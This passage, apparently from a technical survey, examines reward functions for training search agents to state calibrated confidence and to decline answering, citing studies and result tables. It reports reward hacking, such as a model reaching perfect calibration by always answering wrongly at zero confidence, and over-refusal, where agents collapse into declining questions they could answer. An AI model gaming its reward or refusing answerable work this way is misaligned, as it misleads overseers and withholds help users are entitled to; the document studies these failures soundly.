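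Such an agent can still learn to state higher confidence if it sometimes answers correctly. If a fifth of its answers are right, stating any confidence between 0% and 40% would earn more reward than stating 0%. But if it writes "unknown" every time, raising its confidence alone would lower its reward, and giving better answers at 0% confidence would leave the reward unchanged. To earn more, it has to give a better answer and state higher confidence in the same attempt, which may rarely happen by chance.

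A heavier penalty goes further and makes wrong answers pay. If the penalty has weight *λ*,

reward = *y* − *λ*(*q* − *y*)²

and an agent that states *p* can expect *p* − *λp*(1 − *p*). With *λ* = 2 this is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. An agent whose best answer has a 40% chance of being right expects to lose 0.08, so it does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

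In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this problem. Stating the true probability must maximize the expected reward, and that maximum must rise with the chance of being right. A weighted Brier penalty meets both conditions for any weight up to 1. A reward of 1 for a right answer combined with the logarithmic score does not, because the agent can expect a higher reward by giving up whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%.

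They trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with each reward on HotpotQA questions that came with passages, some of them missing. With the last two rewards in the table, the model lost the largest proportion of its right answers on the hard questions, as one would expect if it gave up when its chances were poor:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
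| With Brier penalty, weight 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With Brier penalty, weight 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Models don't always exploit rewards that can be gamed. The double penalty did no noticeable harm on one set of mathematics problems, but reduced accuracy to almost zero on a harder set. Damani and colleagues likewise found that the logarithmic score led a model to give up on a simple guessing task but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only a few points. Removing the reward for right answers is much riskier. When they trained a model on the Brier score alone, it reached an ECE of zero, which is perfect calibration, by always giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them.

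Even a reward that passes the theoretical test can fail in training. One of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. At 20% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.22 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.40 under RLCR. Accuracy on the easier problems in the harder mathematics set fell from 53% to 33% with this reward. The weak incentive to be right at low confidence may explain the drop.

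Another approach is to train answers and confidence separately. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) gives the reasoning an outcome reward and the confidence statement its own reward, so the model can't earn a better confidence reward by answering badly. The target for confidence is a weighted average of whether this attempt was right (100% or 0%) and the share of all attempts at the question that were right. But the penalty is the absolute distance between the stated confidence and this target, which can encourage exaggeration. Suppose six out of ten attempts are right, the two parts of the target are weighted equally, and the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. The targets are then 80% for right attempts and 30% for wrong ones, and the model minimizes its average penalty by always stating 80%, although only 60% of its attempts are right.

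### Calibration Agentic RL

Xuan and colleagues applied these ideas to search agents. Their method, Calibration Agentic RL, builds on Search-R1, an existing method for training search agents with an outcome reward. They trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on a mixture of Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a retriever over the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The agents had to write a confidence between 0 and 100 after each answer, and lost reward if they left it out.

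The experiment compared three rewards for confidence. The first used RLCR's full Brier penalty, and the second used the same penalty with a weight of one third. The third, the margin-separated reward, always gives a right answer at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. The table shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets. Training did not include SimpleQA-verified.

| Model and reward | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA-verified |
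|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | | | |
| Outcome only | 0.528 (43.1%) | 0.699 (27.4%) | 0.610 (34.8%) |
| Full Brier penalty | 0.091 (22.3%) | 0.148 (24.3%) | 0.027 (21.2%) |
| One-third Brier penalty | 0.307 (44.5%) | 0.329 (28.5%) | 0.203 (35.8%) |
| Margin-separated | 0.303 (45.5%) | 0.286 (29.2%) | 0.192 (36.6%) |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | |
| Outcome only | 0.363 (61.1%) | 0.424 (54.8%) | 0.441 (40.7%) |
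| Full Brier penalty | 0.221 (65.2%) | 0.330 (48.7%) | 0.050 (24.4%) |
| One-third Brier penalty | 0.281 (67.7%) | 0.368 (52.8%) | 0.177 (40.5%) |
| Margin-separated | 0.238 (69.3%) | 0.326 (56.8%) | 0.150 (40.9%) |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Outcome only | 0.452 (45.7%) | 0.408 (46.6%) | 0.287 (42.2%) |
| Full Brier penalty | 0.115 (28.5%) | 0.184 (36.6%) | 0.036 (33.1%) |
| One-third Brier penalty | 0.274 (44.2%) | 0.281 (45.0%) | 0.127 (40.1%) |
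| Margin-separated | 0.272 (45.5%) | 0.269 (45.9%) | 0.106 (41.8%) |

The full penalty gave the lowest ECE in eight of the nine comparisons, but it also made the agent less accurate in eight of them. The margin-separated reward reduced ECE in every comparison, and accuracy either rose or stayed within a point of the original agent's.

Xuan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy under the full penalty as reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend. But the agents seem to have got stuck at a low reward instead. An agent's average reward under RLCR is its accuracy minus its Brier score. On Natural Questions, the 3B agent trained with the full penalty earned 0.223 − 0.091 = 0.132. The original agent could have earned 0.186 by stating 43% confidence in every answer. An agent that had exploited the reward should have earned more than 0.186.

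It is unclear why these agents got stuck while Tan and colleagues' model, also Qwen2.5-3B, kept its accuracy with the same reward. Their model received its passages instead of searching for them, and it answered about 66% of ordinary HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 27% for the search agent. An agent that is seldom right earns more reward by lowering its confidence early in training, and after that, correct answers add little reward.

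The training algorithm may also matter. All three studies used versions of GRPO, which compares each attempt with others at the same question. Standard GRPO divides the differences in reward by their spread. If every attempt at a question is wrong, the rewards differ only because of the stated confidence, and the division turns small differences into a strong push towards 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out the division.

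### Is the margin-separated reward accurate?

The margin-separated reward has two positive constants, *β*₁ and *β*₂:

- a right answer earns 1 + *β*₁(2*q* − *q*²)
- a wrong answer loses *β*₂*q*²

To find the best confidence to state, set the derivative of the expected reward to zero:

2*β*₁*p*(1 − *q*) − 2*β*₂(1 − *p*)*q* = 0

which gives

*q* = *β*₁*p* / (*β*₁*p* + *β*₂(1 − *p*))

This equals *p* only if the two constants are equal. If *β*₂ is twice *β*₁, the agent should state 43% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. If *β*₁ is twice *β*₂, it should state 75%. Tan and colleagues' general conditions also imply that the constants must be equal. Unequal constants only multiply the odds by *β*₁/*β*₂, so a developer who knows this ratio can correct the stated confidence by dividing its odds by the ratio.

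If both constants equal *β*, the margin-separated reward is a weighted Brier penalty in another form. Dividing it by 1 + *β* gives exactly the weighted reward with

*λ* = *β* / (1 + *β*)

So *β* = 1/2 corresponds to the one-third penalty, and *β* = 1 to a penalty of one half. As *β* grows, the penalty approaches the full penalty but never reaches it.

The margin-separated reward did better than the one-third penalty on both accuracy and ECE in all nine comparisons. Xuan and colleagues conclude that strictly separating the rewards for right and wrong answers is essential, but separation can't explain this difference because the one-third penalty also separates them. Under that penalty, a right answer earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. The difference could come from a different weight, unequal constants or chance variation between training runs.

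### Mostly 0% or 100%?

In most of these results, the trained agents' ECE and Brier scores are nearly identical. For the 3B agent with the full penalty on Natural Questions, both are 0.091. The two scores would match if the agent stated only 0% or 100%, because each wrong answer at 100% or right answer at 0% would add the same amount to both. Other combinations of confidence and accuracy can also make the scores equal, so the match doesn't prove that the agent used only those two values.

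AUROC provides a test. If an agent states only 0% and 100%, and gives all its right answers 100%, then

AUROC = 1 − ECE / (2 × (1 − accuracy))

For the 3B agent this predicts 0.941, exactly the reported value. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B with the full penalty, the formula matches the reported AUROC to within 0.002 on all three question sets. These agents probably gave almost every answer a confidence near 0% or 100%.

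If so, the 3B agent stated about 100% on 31% of the Natural Questions and was right on about 71% of those. A perfectly calibrated agent would have stated 71% on them. On the rest, the 3B agent stated about 0% and was almost always wrong, so its confidence was in effect a yes-or-no judgment of whether it had found the answer. The rise in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.941 may also overstate how well the agent could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it gave up on hard questions and wrote "unknown", as Tan and colleagues' model sometimes did, recognizing those answers as wrong would take no skill.

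The formula doesn't fit the agents trained with the margin-separated reward. On Natural Questions, it predicts an AUROC of 0.722 for the 3B agent, but the measured value was 0.699. That agent must have given some right answers low confidence or used intermediate confidence values.

Its Brier score of 0.303 was also worse than the 0.248 it would have had by always stating its overall accuracy, 45.5%, as its confidence. All three models did worse than this baseline on both question sets used in training. They all beat it on SimpleQA-verified, perhaps because it is easier to notice that a search for an obscure fact has failed. The margin-separated reward therefore made the agents much less overconfident, but they still had plenty of overconfidence that rescaling could correct.

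### From a fixed collection to live search

Xuan and colleagues then gave the agents live web search and tested them again on SimpleQA-verified, without further training. In each cell, the first number is for the original agent and the second is for the one trained with the margin-separated reward. The last column shows the Brier score the trained agent would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence.

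| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant agent's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 | 0.219 → 0.175 | 0.181 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% → 71.0% | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 | 0.204 → 0.180 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% → 85.0% | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 | 0.140 → 0.073 | 0.128 |

The improvement carried over to all three models but was large only for Qwen3-4B. Its Brier score of 0.073 is far below the constant agent's, so it had learned more than just its average accuracy on the web. The 3B agent barely beat the constant agent.

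AUROC fell for the other two models. Their original confidence was too high but ranked the answers better than the trained confidence did, so rescaling it might have worked about as well as training. Xuan and colleagues didn't test rescaling with live search.

The margin-separated reward also helped a 3B agent that solves math problems by running code. The agent's ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the much harder AIME 2025, its ECE fell only from 0.687 to 0.519, and the agent was still extremely overconfident.

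### Imitation or reward?

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler way to train confidence. The developer collects a model's answers, attaches a suitable confidence to each, and trains the model to reproduce these examples. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning, with the same reward as RLCR, on five sets of factual questions. One supervised version set the target confidence to the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and the other used four levels of confidence.

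| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Share of wrong answers above 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| One fitted temperature | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Supervised, overlap target | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| Supervised, four levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Supervised training removed most of the confident errors but made the model less accurate, and its ECE was no better than with a fitted temperature. Reinforcement learning did best on all three measures. One likely advantage is that its feedback is based on the model's current answers, while supervised targets are based on those of an earlier version, whose accuracy may differ from that of the trained model.

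The trained model learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. Its ECE of 0.036 doesn't show this, because a model that gets about a quarter of its answers right could also reach a low ECE by stating 25% confidence every time. The evidence comes from a separate evaluation by Guo and colleagues, in which the trained model was right 35.8% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.166 (lower is better). An agent that always stated 35.8% confidence would have scored 0.230.

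Before training, the model may already have had much of the information it needed to state accurate confidence. Guo and colleagues compared its internal activations before and after training and found little change. The main difference was in the digits it output for its confidence, which before training had been high for right and wrong answers alike.

Training on supervised examples before reinforcement learning can also help. Damani and colleagues first trained a model to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty in mathematics problems, written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, and then used RLCR. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 with RLCR alone to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a one-line instruction to the prompt not to do this brought accuracy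 back to 49.8%.

### Training confidence during the run

The methods so far train agents to state one confidence number after the answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Training used a Brier score to reward or penalize the confidence at each step, based on the attempt's final outcome. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempted each task six times per round of training.

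On ALFWorld's household tasks, four versions of this reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The agents still completed about a fifth of their tasks. Most of the improvement came from learning how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

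The agents did get better at telling which individual tasks would succeed. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Hathidara then separated two skills that this AUROC combines: recognizing which tasks are hard, and recognizing which attempts at the same task are going well. On ALFWorld, only the first skill improved, most clearly at the first step, before the agent had seen any result of its actions. In TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games, agents also improved at the second skill during the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt.

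A search agent needs both skills. In the poem example, an agent might learn that questions about old exam papers usually go badly and state 20% confidence from the start. That would be reasonable on average, but the user wouldn't know that the agent had opened the wrong month's exam in this run. The second skill may be hard to learn if every step is labelled with the final outcome, because that label doesn't show which step went wrong. Hathidara trained only once with each version of the reward on ALFWorld, so the differences between versions may be due to chance.

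### Larger models and longer answers

An agent trained in any of these ways learns how likely the grader is to accept its answer. If the grader rejects 15% of right answers because of their wording and never accepts a wrong one, the agent scores best by stating 51% confidence in an answer that is 60% likely to be true. Search-R1 grades by exact match, which makes this kind of error likely. Improving the grader would help more than improving the reward, because even with a perfect reward, the agent's confidence would reflect the grader's mistakes.

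Short answers are fairly easy to grade. In a long report, some claims may be right, some wrong and some impossible to check, so a single reward of 1 or 0 doesn't describe the result. Tan and colleagues leave answers that deserve partial credit to future work, and Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how their method would handle long reports.

Model size is the other major gap. Xuan and colleagues' search agents had at most 7 billion parameters, and Hathidara's largest agent had 14 billion. Larger models might estimate their chances better, and they are right more often, which should make them less likely to get stuck at 0%. They might also be better at exploiting a flawed reward. Developers can check for the kind of gaming found in small models by training a second copy with an outcome reward alone and comparing the two copies' accuracy on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found the largest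 relative losses in accuracy on such questions.

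## When should a search agent decline to answer?

An agent should decline to answer when its best answer is so likely to be wrong that giving it would do the user more harm than good. The more harm an error would do, the more confident the agent should be before it answers. The rule for setting this confidence threshold is simple, but agents trained to follow such rules have often learned to decline far more than they should.

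### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the agent should answer above that threshold and decline below it. With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace the rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on errors in recognition systems.

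An agent with inaccurate confidence can lose many points by following the rule. The overconfident agent from the earlier examples, which states 95%, 80% or 30%, would answer 70 of its 100 questions at *t* = 0.75, getting 36 right and 34 wrong for a score of −66. Rescaling its confidence to 60%, 40% and 10% would make it decline every question and score 0. The sorting agent, which is right on 36 of the 40 answers it gives at 90%, would answer only those 40 and score 24.

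The threshold also depends on the user. A wrong poem title matters little to someone who wants it for a pub quiz, but it may matter a lot to an editor about to print it. Both can apply their own thresholds if the agent states its confidence, rather than only answering or declining based on a threshold built into it.

### Refusals and calibration

Studies of declining usually report three figures:

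- accuracy, the share of all questions the agent answers correctly
- precision, the share of the answers it gives that are right
- refusal rate, the share of all questions it declines

Declining amounts to setting a confidence threshold and answering only when confidence is above it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports this view of how models decide. In that 2026 study, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model declined more often when its instructions set a higher threshold. The confidence it had given earlier, when it could not decline, helped predict which questions it would decline.

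A good refusal record doesn't prove that an agent is calibrated, because refusals depend only on whether its confidence is above or below the threshold, not on how far. With a threshold of 75%, an agent declines the same questions whether it is 76% or 99% confident in the rest. With a threshold of 90%, the inflated agent from the first section would decline exactly the 61 questions it gets wrong, even though its confidence is badly miscalibrated.

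The refusal rate alone doesn't show whether an agent declines the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, refusal rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the variation came from how willing each model was to answer at all, rather than from whether a right answer was available.

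The user's wording can also affect how often an agent declines to answer. In Pagadala and colleagues' tests with neutral evidence, gpt-oss's refusal rate rose by 41 points and Qwen3.5's by 21 when the user insisted on a wrong answer.

### Why search agents rarely decline

An outcome reward gives nothing for declining to answer, so training with one should make refusals rarer. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 80 questions that require several facts, 20 from each of four test sets. It compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version of the same model that was trained to search using rewards for correct answers. Both models had instructions to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve the question.

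| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 41.25% | 51.25% |
| Precision | 50.76% | 53.24% |
| Refusal rate | 18.75% | 3.65% |

These percentages correspond to 15 refusals before training and 3 after it. Right answers rose from 33 to 41 and wrong ones from 32 to 36. Liu and colleagues conclude that training damaged the model's awareness of its limits, but whether a user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point, the agent scores higher after training only when the penalty for a wrong answer is under 2 points. With only 80 questions, the rise in wrong answers could be due to chance.

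Access to search may make models less likely to decline, even without extra training. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions. Half were unanswerable because they concerned the future, had a false premise or left out something essential. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions the models correctly declined fell from about 54% to 48%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61% to 28%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average.

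The pages a search returns probably explain part of the effect. Few web pages say that a question has no answer. On unanswerable questions, the models declined 16% to 20% of the time when they retrieved only pages that seemed to support an answer, and at least 89% of the time when they retrieved only pages indicating that there was none.

Prompts can partly restore refusals. In six of the models, correct refusals rose from 50% to between 60% and 63% when the models were told that declining was acceptable, shown examples, or asked to judge first whether the question was answerable. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points.

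### Rewarding "I don't know"

One way to train a search agent to decline is to reward it for doing so. Liu and colleagues' method gives "I don't know" a reward of 0.5, but only if none of the agent's attempts at the same question is right. When they used this reward from the start of training, the agent learned to decline hard questions instead of working on them.

This may be because declining earns a higher average reward the more often the agent declines. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a question, and each answer it gives has a 20% chance of being right. If seven attempts give answers, there is a 79% chance that at least one is right. Declining on the eighth then earns 0.10 on average, while answering earns 0.20. But if the other seven all decline, none of them can be right, so declining on the eighth earns 0.5.

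Liu and colleagues therefore leave the reward off early in training, except when the agent declines less than 5% of the time. They switch it on when accuracy on a separate set of questions stops improving. Even then, they withhold it on questions where the agent gives many different answers across attempts, which they take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

On the full test sets, the 7B agent's average accuracy was 50.5% and its precision was 57.8%. Both figures were 51.7% for an agent trained with an outcome reward alone. Without the restrictions on the reward, so that every refusal earned 0.5, a 3B agent declined 53% of questions and had an accuracy of 30.6%. With the full method, the refusal rate was 17% and accuracy was 44.8%.

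### AWA-RL

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, went further and set the reward for declining separately for each question. They used this method, called abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for up to 20 rounds per question. The agent could answer "not enough information", and a larger model graded its answers.

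Adding unanswerable questions to the training data, one of the simpler approaches tested first, had unpredictable effects. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch declined to answer 52% of the test questions, while an agent that had first learned to search by imitating a stronger model declined only 2%.

A fixed reward for declining worked even worse for the agent trained from scratch. If the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for declining, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeds *r*. Setting *r* to 0.05 should therefore make an agent decline only when its chance is below 5%, but this agent declined 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly.

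One likely cause is that the training algorithm, GRPO, magnifies small differences in reward. If 15 of 16 attempts at a question are wrong and one declines, GRPO reinforces declining just as strongly whether the reward for it was 0.05 or 1. An agent that is rarely right early in training will produce many sets of attempts like this. The agent that had already learned to search didn't collapse, even with larger rewards for declining.

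AWA-RL first measures how often an ordinary search agent gets each training question right. If that share is *p*, declining earns

1 − *p*^*γ*

where *γ*, between 0 and 1, is what Zhang and colleagues call the "courage" factor. The method also lowers the reward when the agent declines more often than expected and raises it when the agent declines less often. Leaving that adjustment aside, and assuming the agent's chance of being right is still *p*, answering pays when *p* > 1 − *p*^*γ*. With a courage factor of 1, the agent should answer when its chance is above 50%. With a factor of 0.2, it should answer above about 25%. Despite its name, a lower factor makes the agent bolder.

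The table shows average results on three sets of multi-step questions, all for agents that had first learned to search by imitation. RA-F1 is a combined score explained below. The last column gives the score under the threshold rule with *t* = 0.75.

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Accuracy | Refusal rate | Precision | RA-F1 | Points per 100 questions if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
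| None | 0% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 0.556 | −76 |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 25% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 0.585 | −31 |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% | 0.568 | −15 |
| AWA-RL, courage 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 0.561 | −2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 0.553 | −33 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 80% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 0.540 | +3 |

With a courage factor of 0.2, precision rose by about 10 points and accuracy fell by about 2. Compared with the agent that got no reward for declining, this agent declined 180 more questions per 1,000, giving 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. It also had higher accuracy and precision than the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2.

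The agents follow their thresholds only loosely. An agent that answers only when its chance of being right is above 80% should be right on more than 80% of its answers, but the agent with a fixed reward of 0.8 was right on 74.7%. These results come from a single 7B model and questions about Wikipedia, so larger agents on the live web may respond differently.

### What RA-F1 hides

Zhang and colleagues introduced RA-F1, short for reliability-aware F1, to sum up the trade-off between answering and declining. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which simplifies to

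RA-F1 = 2 × accuracy / (2 − refusal rate)

The RA-F1 formula has no explicit penalty for errors, but it implies one. Answering a question instead of declining it raises RA-F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. At 0.585, the best score in the table, an agent gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 29%. Under the threshold rule, a 29% threshold corresponds to a penalty of about 0.4 points per error, less than half of what a right answer earns.

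When errors carry a large penalty, RA-F1 can rank agents in almost the reverse order of their scores. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the agent with a courage factor of 0.2 loses 31 points per 100 questions, even though it has the highest RA-F1. The agent with the lowest RA-F1 is the only one in the table with a positive score. An agent that declined every question would score 0, better than the other five, but its RA-F1 would also be 0. Reporting accuracy and refusal rate avoids this problem, because readers can then calculate the score for whatever error penalty applies to them.

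### Declining for lack of knowledge

MASH and KbSD, two other training methods, differ in what they reward, so their refusals have different meanings. *MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025) rewards right answers and never directly rewards declining. A right answer earns 1, or less if the agent searched more than necessary. In the strictest version, a right answer found by searching earns nothing if another attempt at the question succeeded without searching. The agent therefore learns to search only when it doesn't know the answer. To get refusals from this agent, Gul and colleagues remove the search tool and count any request to search as declining.

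On Natural Questions, the 3B MASH agent declined 85% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and 19% of those it always got right. Without search, its accuracy was 20.9% and its precision 57.4%, similar to a method that needs labels for what the model knows. With search, its accuracy was 56.4%. A refusal in MASH means that the model can't answer from memory, which is useful for deciding when to search but not when to give up after a search has failed.

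*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) bases the decision to decline on both the model's memory and its search results. It sorts training questions by whether the model usually answers them correctly without searching and whether the retrieved pages are good enough. The agent should decline only if both memory and pages are poor, and it loses reward for declining in any other case. During training, a copy of the model receives these ratings and the right answer, then writes out suitable reasoning. The agent learns to imitate that reasoning without receiving the ratings.

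In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a question about a conductor combined several clues but had no valid answer. The agent searched four times, found incomplete and contradictory evidence, considered one candidate, and replied "I don't know".

The main measure makes it hard to judge how well the method works overall. This "unreliability rate" is 1 minus the sum of the refusal rate and an F1 score for how closely answers match the answer key. On the 7B model, it fell from 57.99% with an earlier method to 41.18% with this one. But the measure gives full credit for every refusal, even when the agent could have answered the question, so an agent that declined everything would get a perfect rate of 0%.

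### Train confidence first, decide later

Che and colleagues argue that agents shouldn't learn to decline during training. They studied the standard penalty rule, where a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed amount. If answering every question would lose points on average, training pushes the model towards declining in general, including on questions it can answer. Once it almost never answers, it gets almost no feedback that could reverse the change.

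They showed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions without search. On 500 questions that it could answer well, the model's median probability of answering fell from about 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. Gul and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a 3B model, which declined every question within 25 steps when the reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer.

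Che and colleagues instead train the model to give an answer and a confidence every time, reward both accuracy and accurate confidence, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. This made the 1.5B model more accurate and better calibrated, and it answered more questions. The confidence came from a small added component that reads the model's internal activations, so the experiment doesn't show that stated confidence would work as well. The experiment also didn't involve search.

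Keeping the threshold out of training also lets the user choose it. The +1/0/−1 reward fixes the threshold at 50% for every question, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. Stating the penalty in the prompt only partly solves this. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained with varying penalties changed its behavior according to the penalty in its prompt, but its behavior varied much less than it did across separate models trained for each penalty.

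### The cost of declining too often

Refusals protect users from errors they are unlikely to spot, because few people will check a long search step by step. But refusals can also withhold correct answers. On logic puzzles in *Honesty over Accuracy*, penalty training cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8% but raised refusals from 0% to 70.3%. Right answers fell from about 52% to about 22%, so roughly four in ten refusals replaced a right answer. Users who lose as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one still come out ahead, but those who lose little from an error do not.

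Liu and colleagues checked their 7B agent's refusals by giving the same questions to a second agent trained only to answer correctly. Each agent had five attempts per question, and the second agent failed on 76.7% of the questions that the first declined. Most of the refusals therefore seem reasonable, but a similar agent could answer almost a quarter of the declined questions.

Search agents may also decline more often on some topics than on others. AWA-RL gives a larger reward for declining questions that the model usually gets wrong. With a courage factor of 0.2, the reward for declining is 0.37 on a question with an estimated success rate of 10%, but only 0.10 on one with a rate of 60%. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who ask about minority cultures or in less common languages might therefore get "not enough information" more often, but they didn't measure whether this happens.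 The different rewards are also hard to justify from the user's side, since a wrong answer is no more harmful just because the model usually does badly on the topic.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that better advice helps only if users remain willing to accept the advice they do get.

### Reporting what the search found

An agent that isn't sure enough to answer can still report what it found. In the poem example, it might have identified the poet and found a fan site's list of collections, but no library catalogue to confirm the list. Its chance of having the right title was 67%, below the 75% threshold for answering. The agent could name the poet, offer the title as a guess, and explain that it couldn't confirm the order of the collections. This would be more useful than just "I don't know" because the user would have the poet's name and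 a likely title, and would know to check a catalogue.

The threshold rule also applies when the agent can offer a guess labeled as unconfirmed. Suppose a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, and declining scores 0. A labeled guess might earn only 0.5 if right, because the user has to check it, and lose only 0.5 if wrong. The guess is better than declining when its chance of being right is above 50%, and a plain answer is better than the guess above 83%. Between those values, including at 67%, the agent should give the labeled guess.

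Most tests can't reward an agent for reporting partial findings because they classify every reply as right, wrong or a refusal. Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it gives partial information without committing to an answer, so a useful partial report scores the same as "I don't know". A fairer test would separately check whether the reported findings are true and whether the agent correctly identified what was missing. It would also need to penalize hedging on answers that the evidence clearly supports, or agents could avoid penalties for errors by hedging everything.

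## How can an agent use its confidence to decide whether to keep searching?

After each search, an agent can stop and answer, search again, start over, or ask a person. Its confidence only partly helps it choose. An agent that is 95% sure has little to gain from another search, but one that is 30% sure may find the answer on the next page or may have no chance of finding it. Even so, retrying whenever confidence is low has worked well on hard browsing questions.

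### What another search is worth

Another search is worth making if

(chance of a right answer after it − chance now) × value of a right answer > cost of the search

An agent has to measure the cost and expected benefit of searching further in the same units, such as money. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses the example of a legal analyst who spends £5 of time on each document and saves £200 by finding a relevant one. The analyst should keep reading as long as the next document has more than a 2.5% chance of being relevant.

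Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and a search costs 5 cents. As in the earlier example, the agent gives its best candidate a 30% chance of being right, and a search finds a supporting page 80% of the time if that candidate is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. A rival candidate has a 25% chance. If the agent finds the page, it keeps its first candidate, and if not, it switches to the rival. Out of 100 cases, it is right in 44 (24 by keeping and 20 by switching). The search raises its chance of being right from 30% to 44%, so it is worth 14 cents, which is more than the 5 cents it costs.

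Now suppose that no rival has more than a 5% chance. If the agent doesn't find the page, the first candidate falls to 10% but is still the most likely. The agent will give the same answer whatever it finds, so the search can't improve its accuracy. Its confidence before searching was 30% in both cases. A search is valuable only if it could change what the agent does, which includes declining to answer when a wrong answer would be worse than none.

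High confidence is more informative, because an agent with confidence *p* can gain at most 1 − *p* from more searching. At 96% confidence, even a search certain to reveal the truth would be worth only 4 cents, so the agent should stop.

Looking only one search ahead can make an agent stop too early. In the poem example, finding the exam paper doesn't reveal the title, but it makes the next search possible. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) proves that the one-step rule is optimal if no result can raise the value of a further search. Otherwise, the agent should weigh the benefit of the whole planned sequence against the resources it uses.

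### When to ask a person

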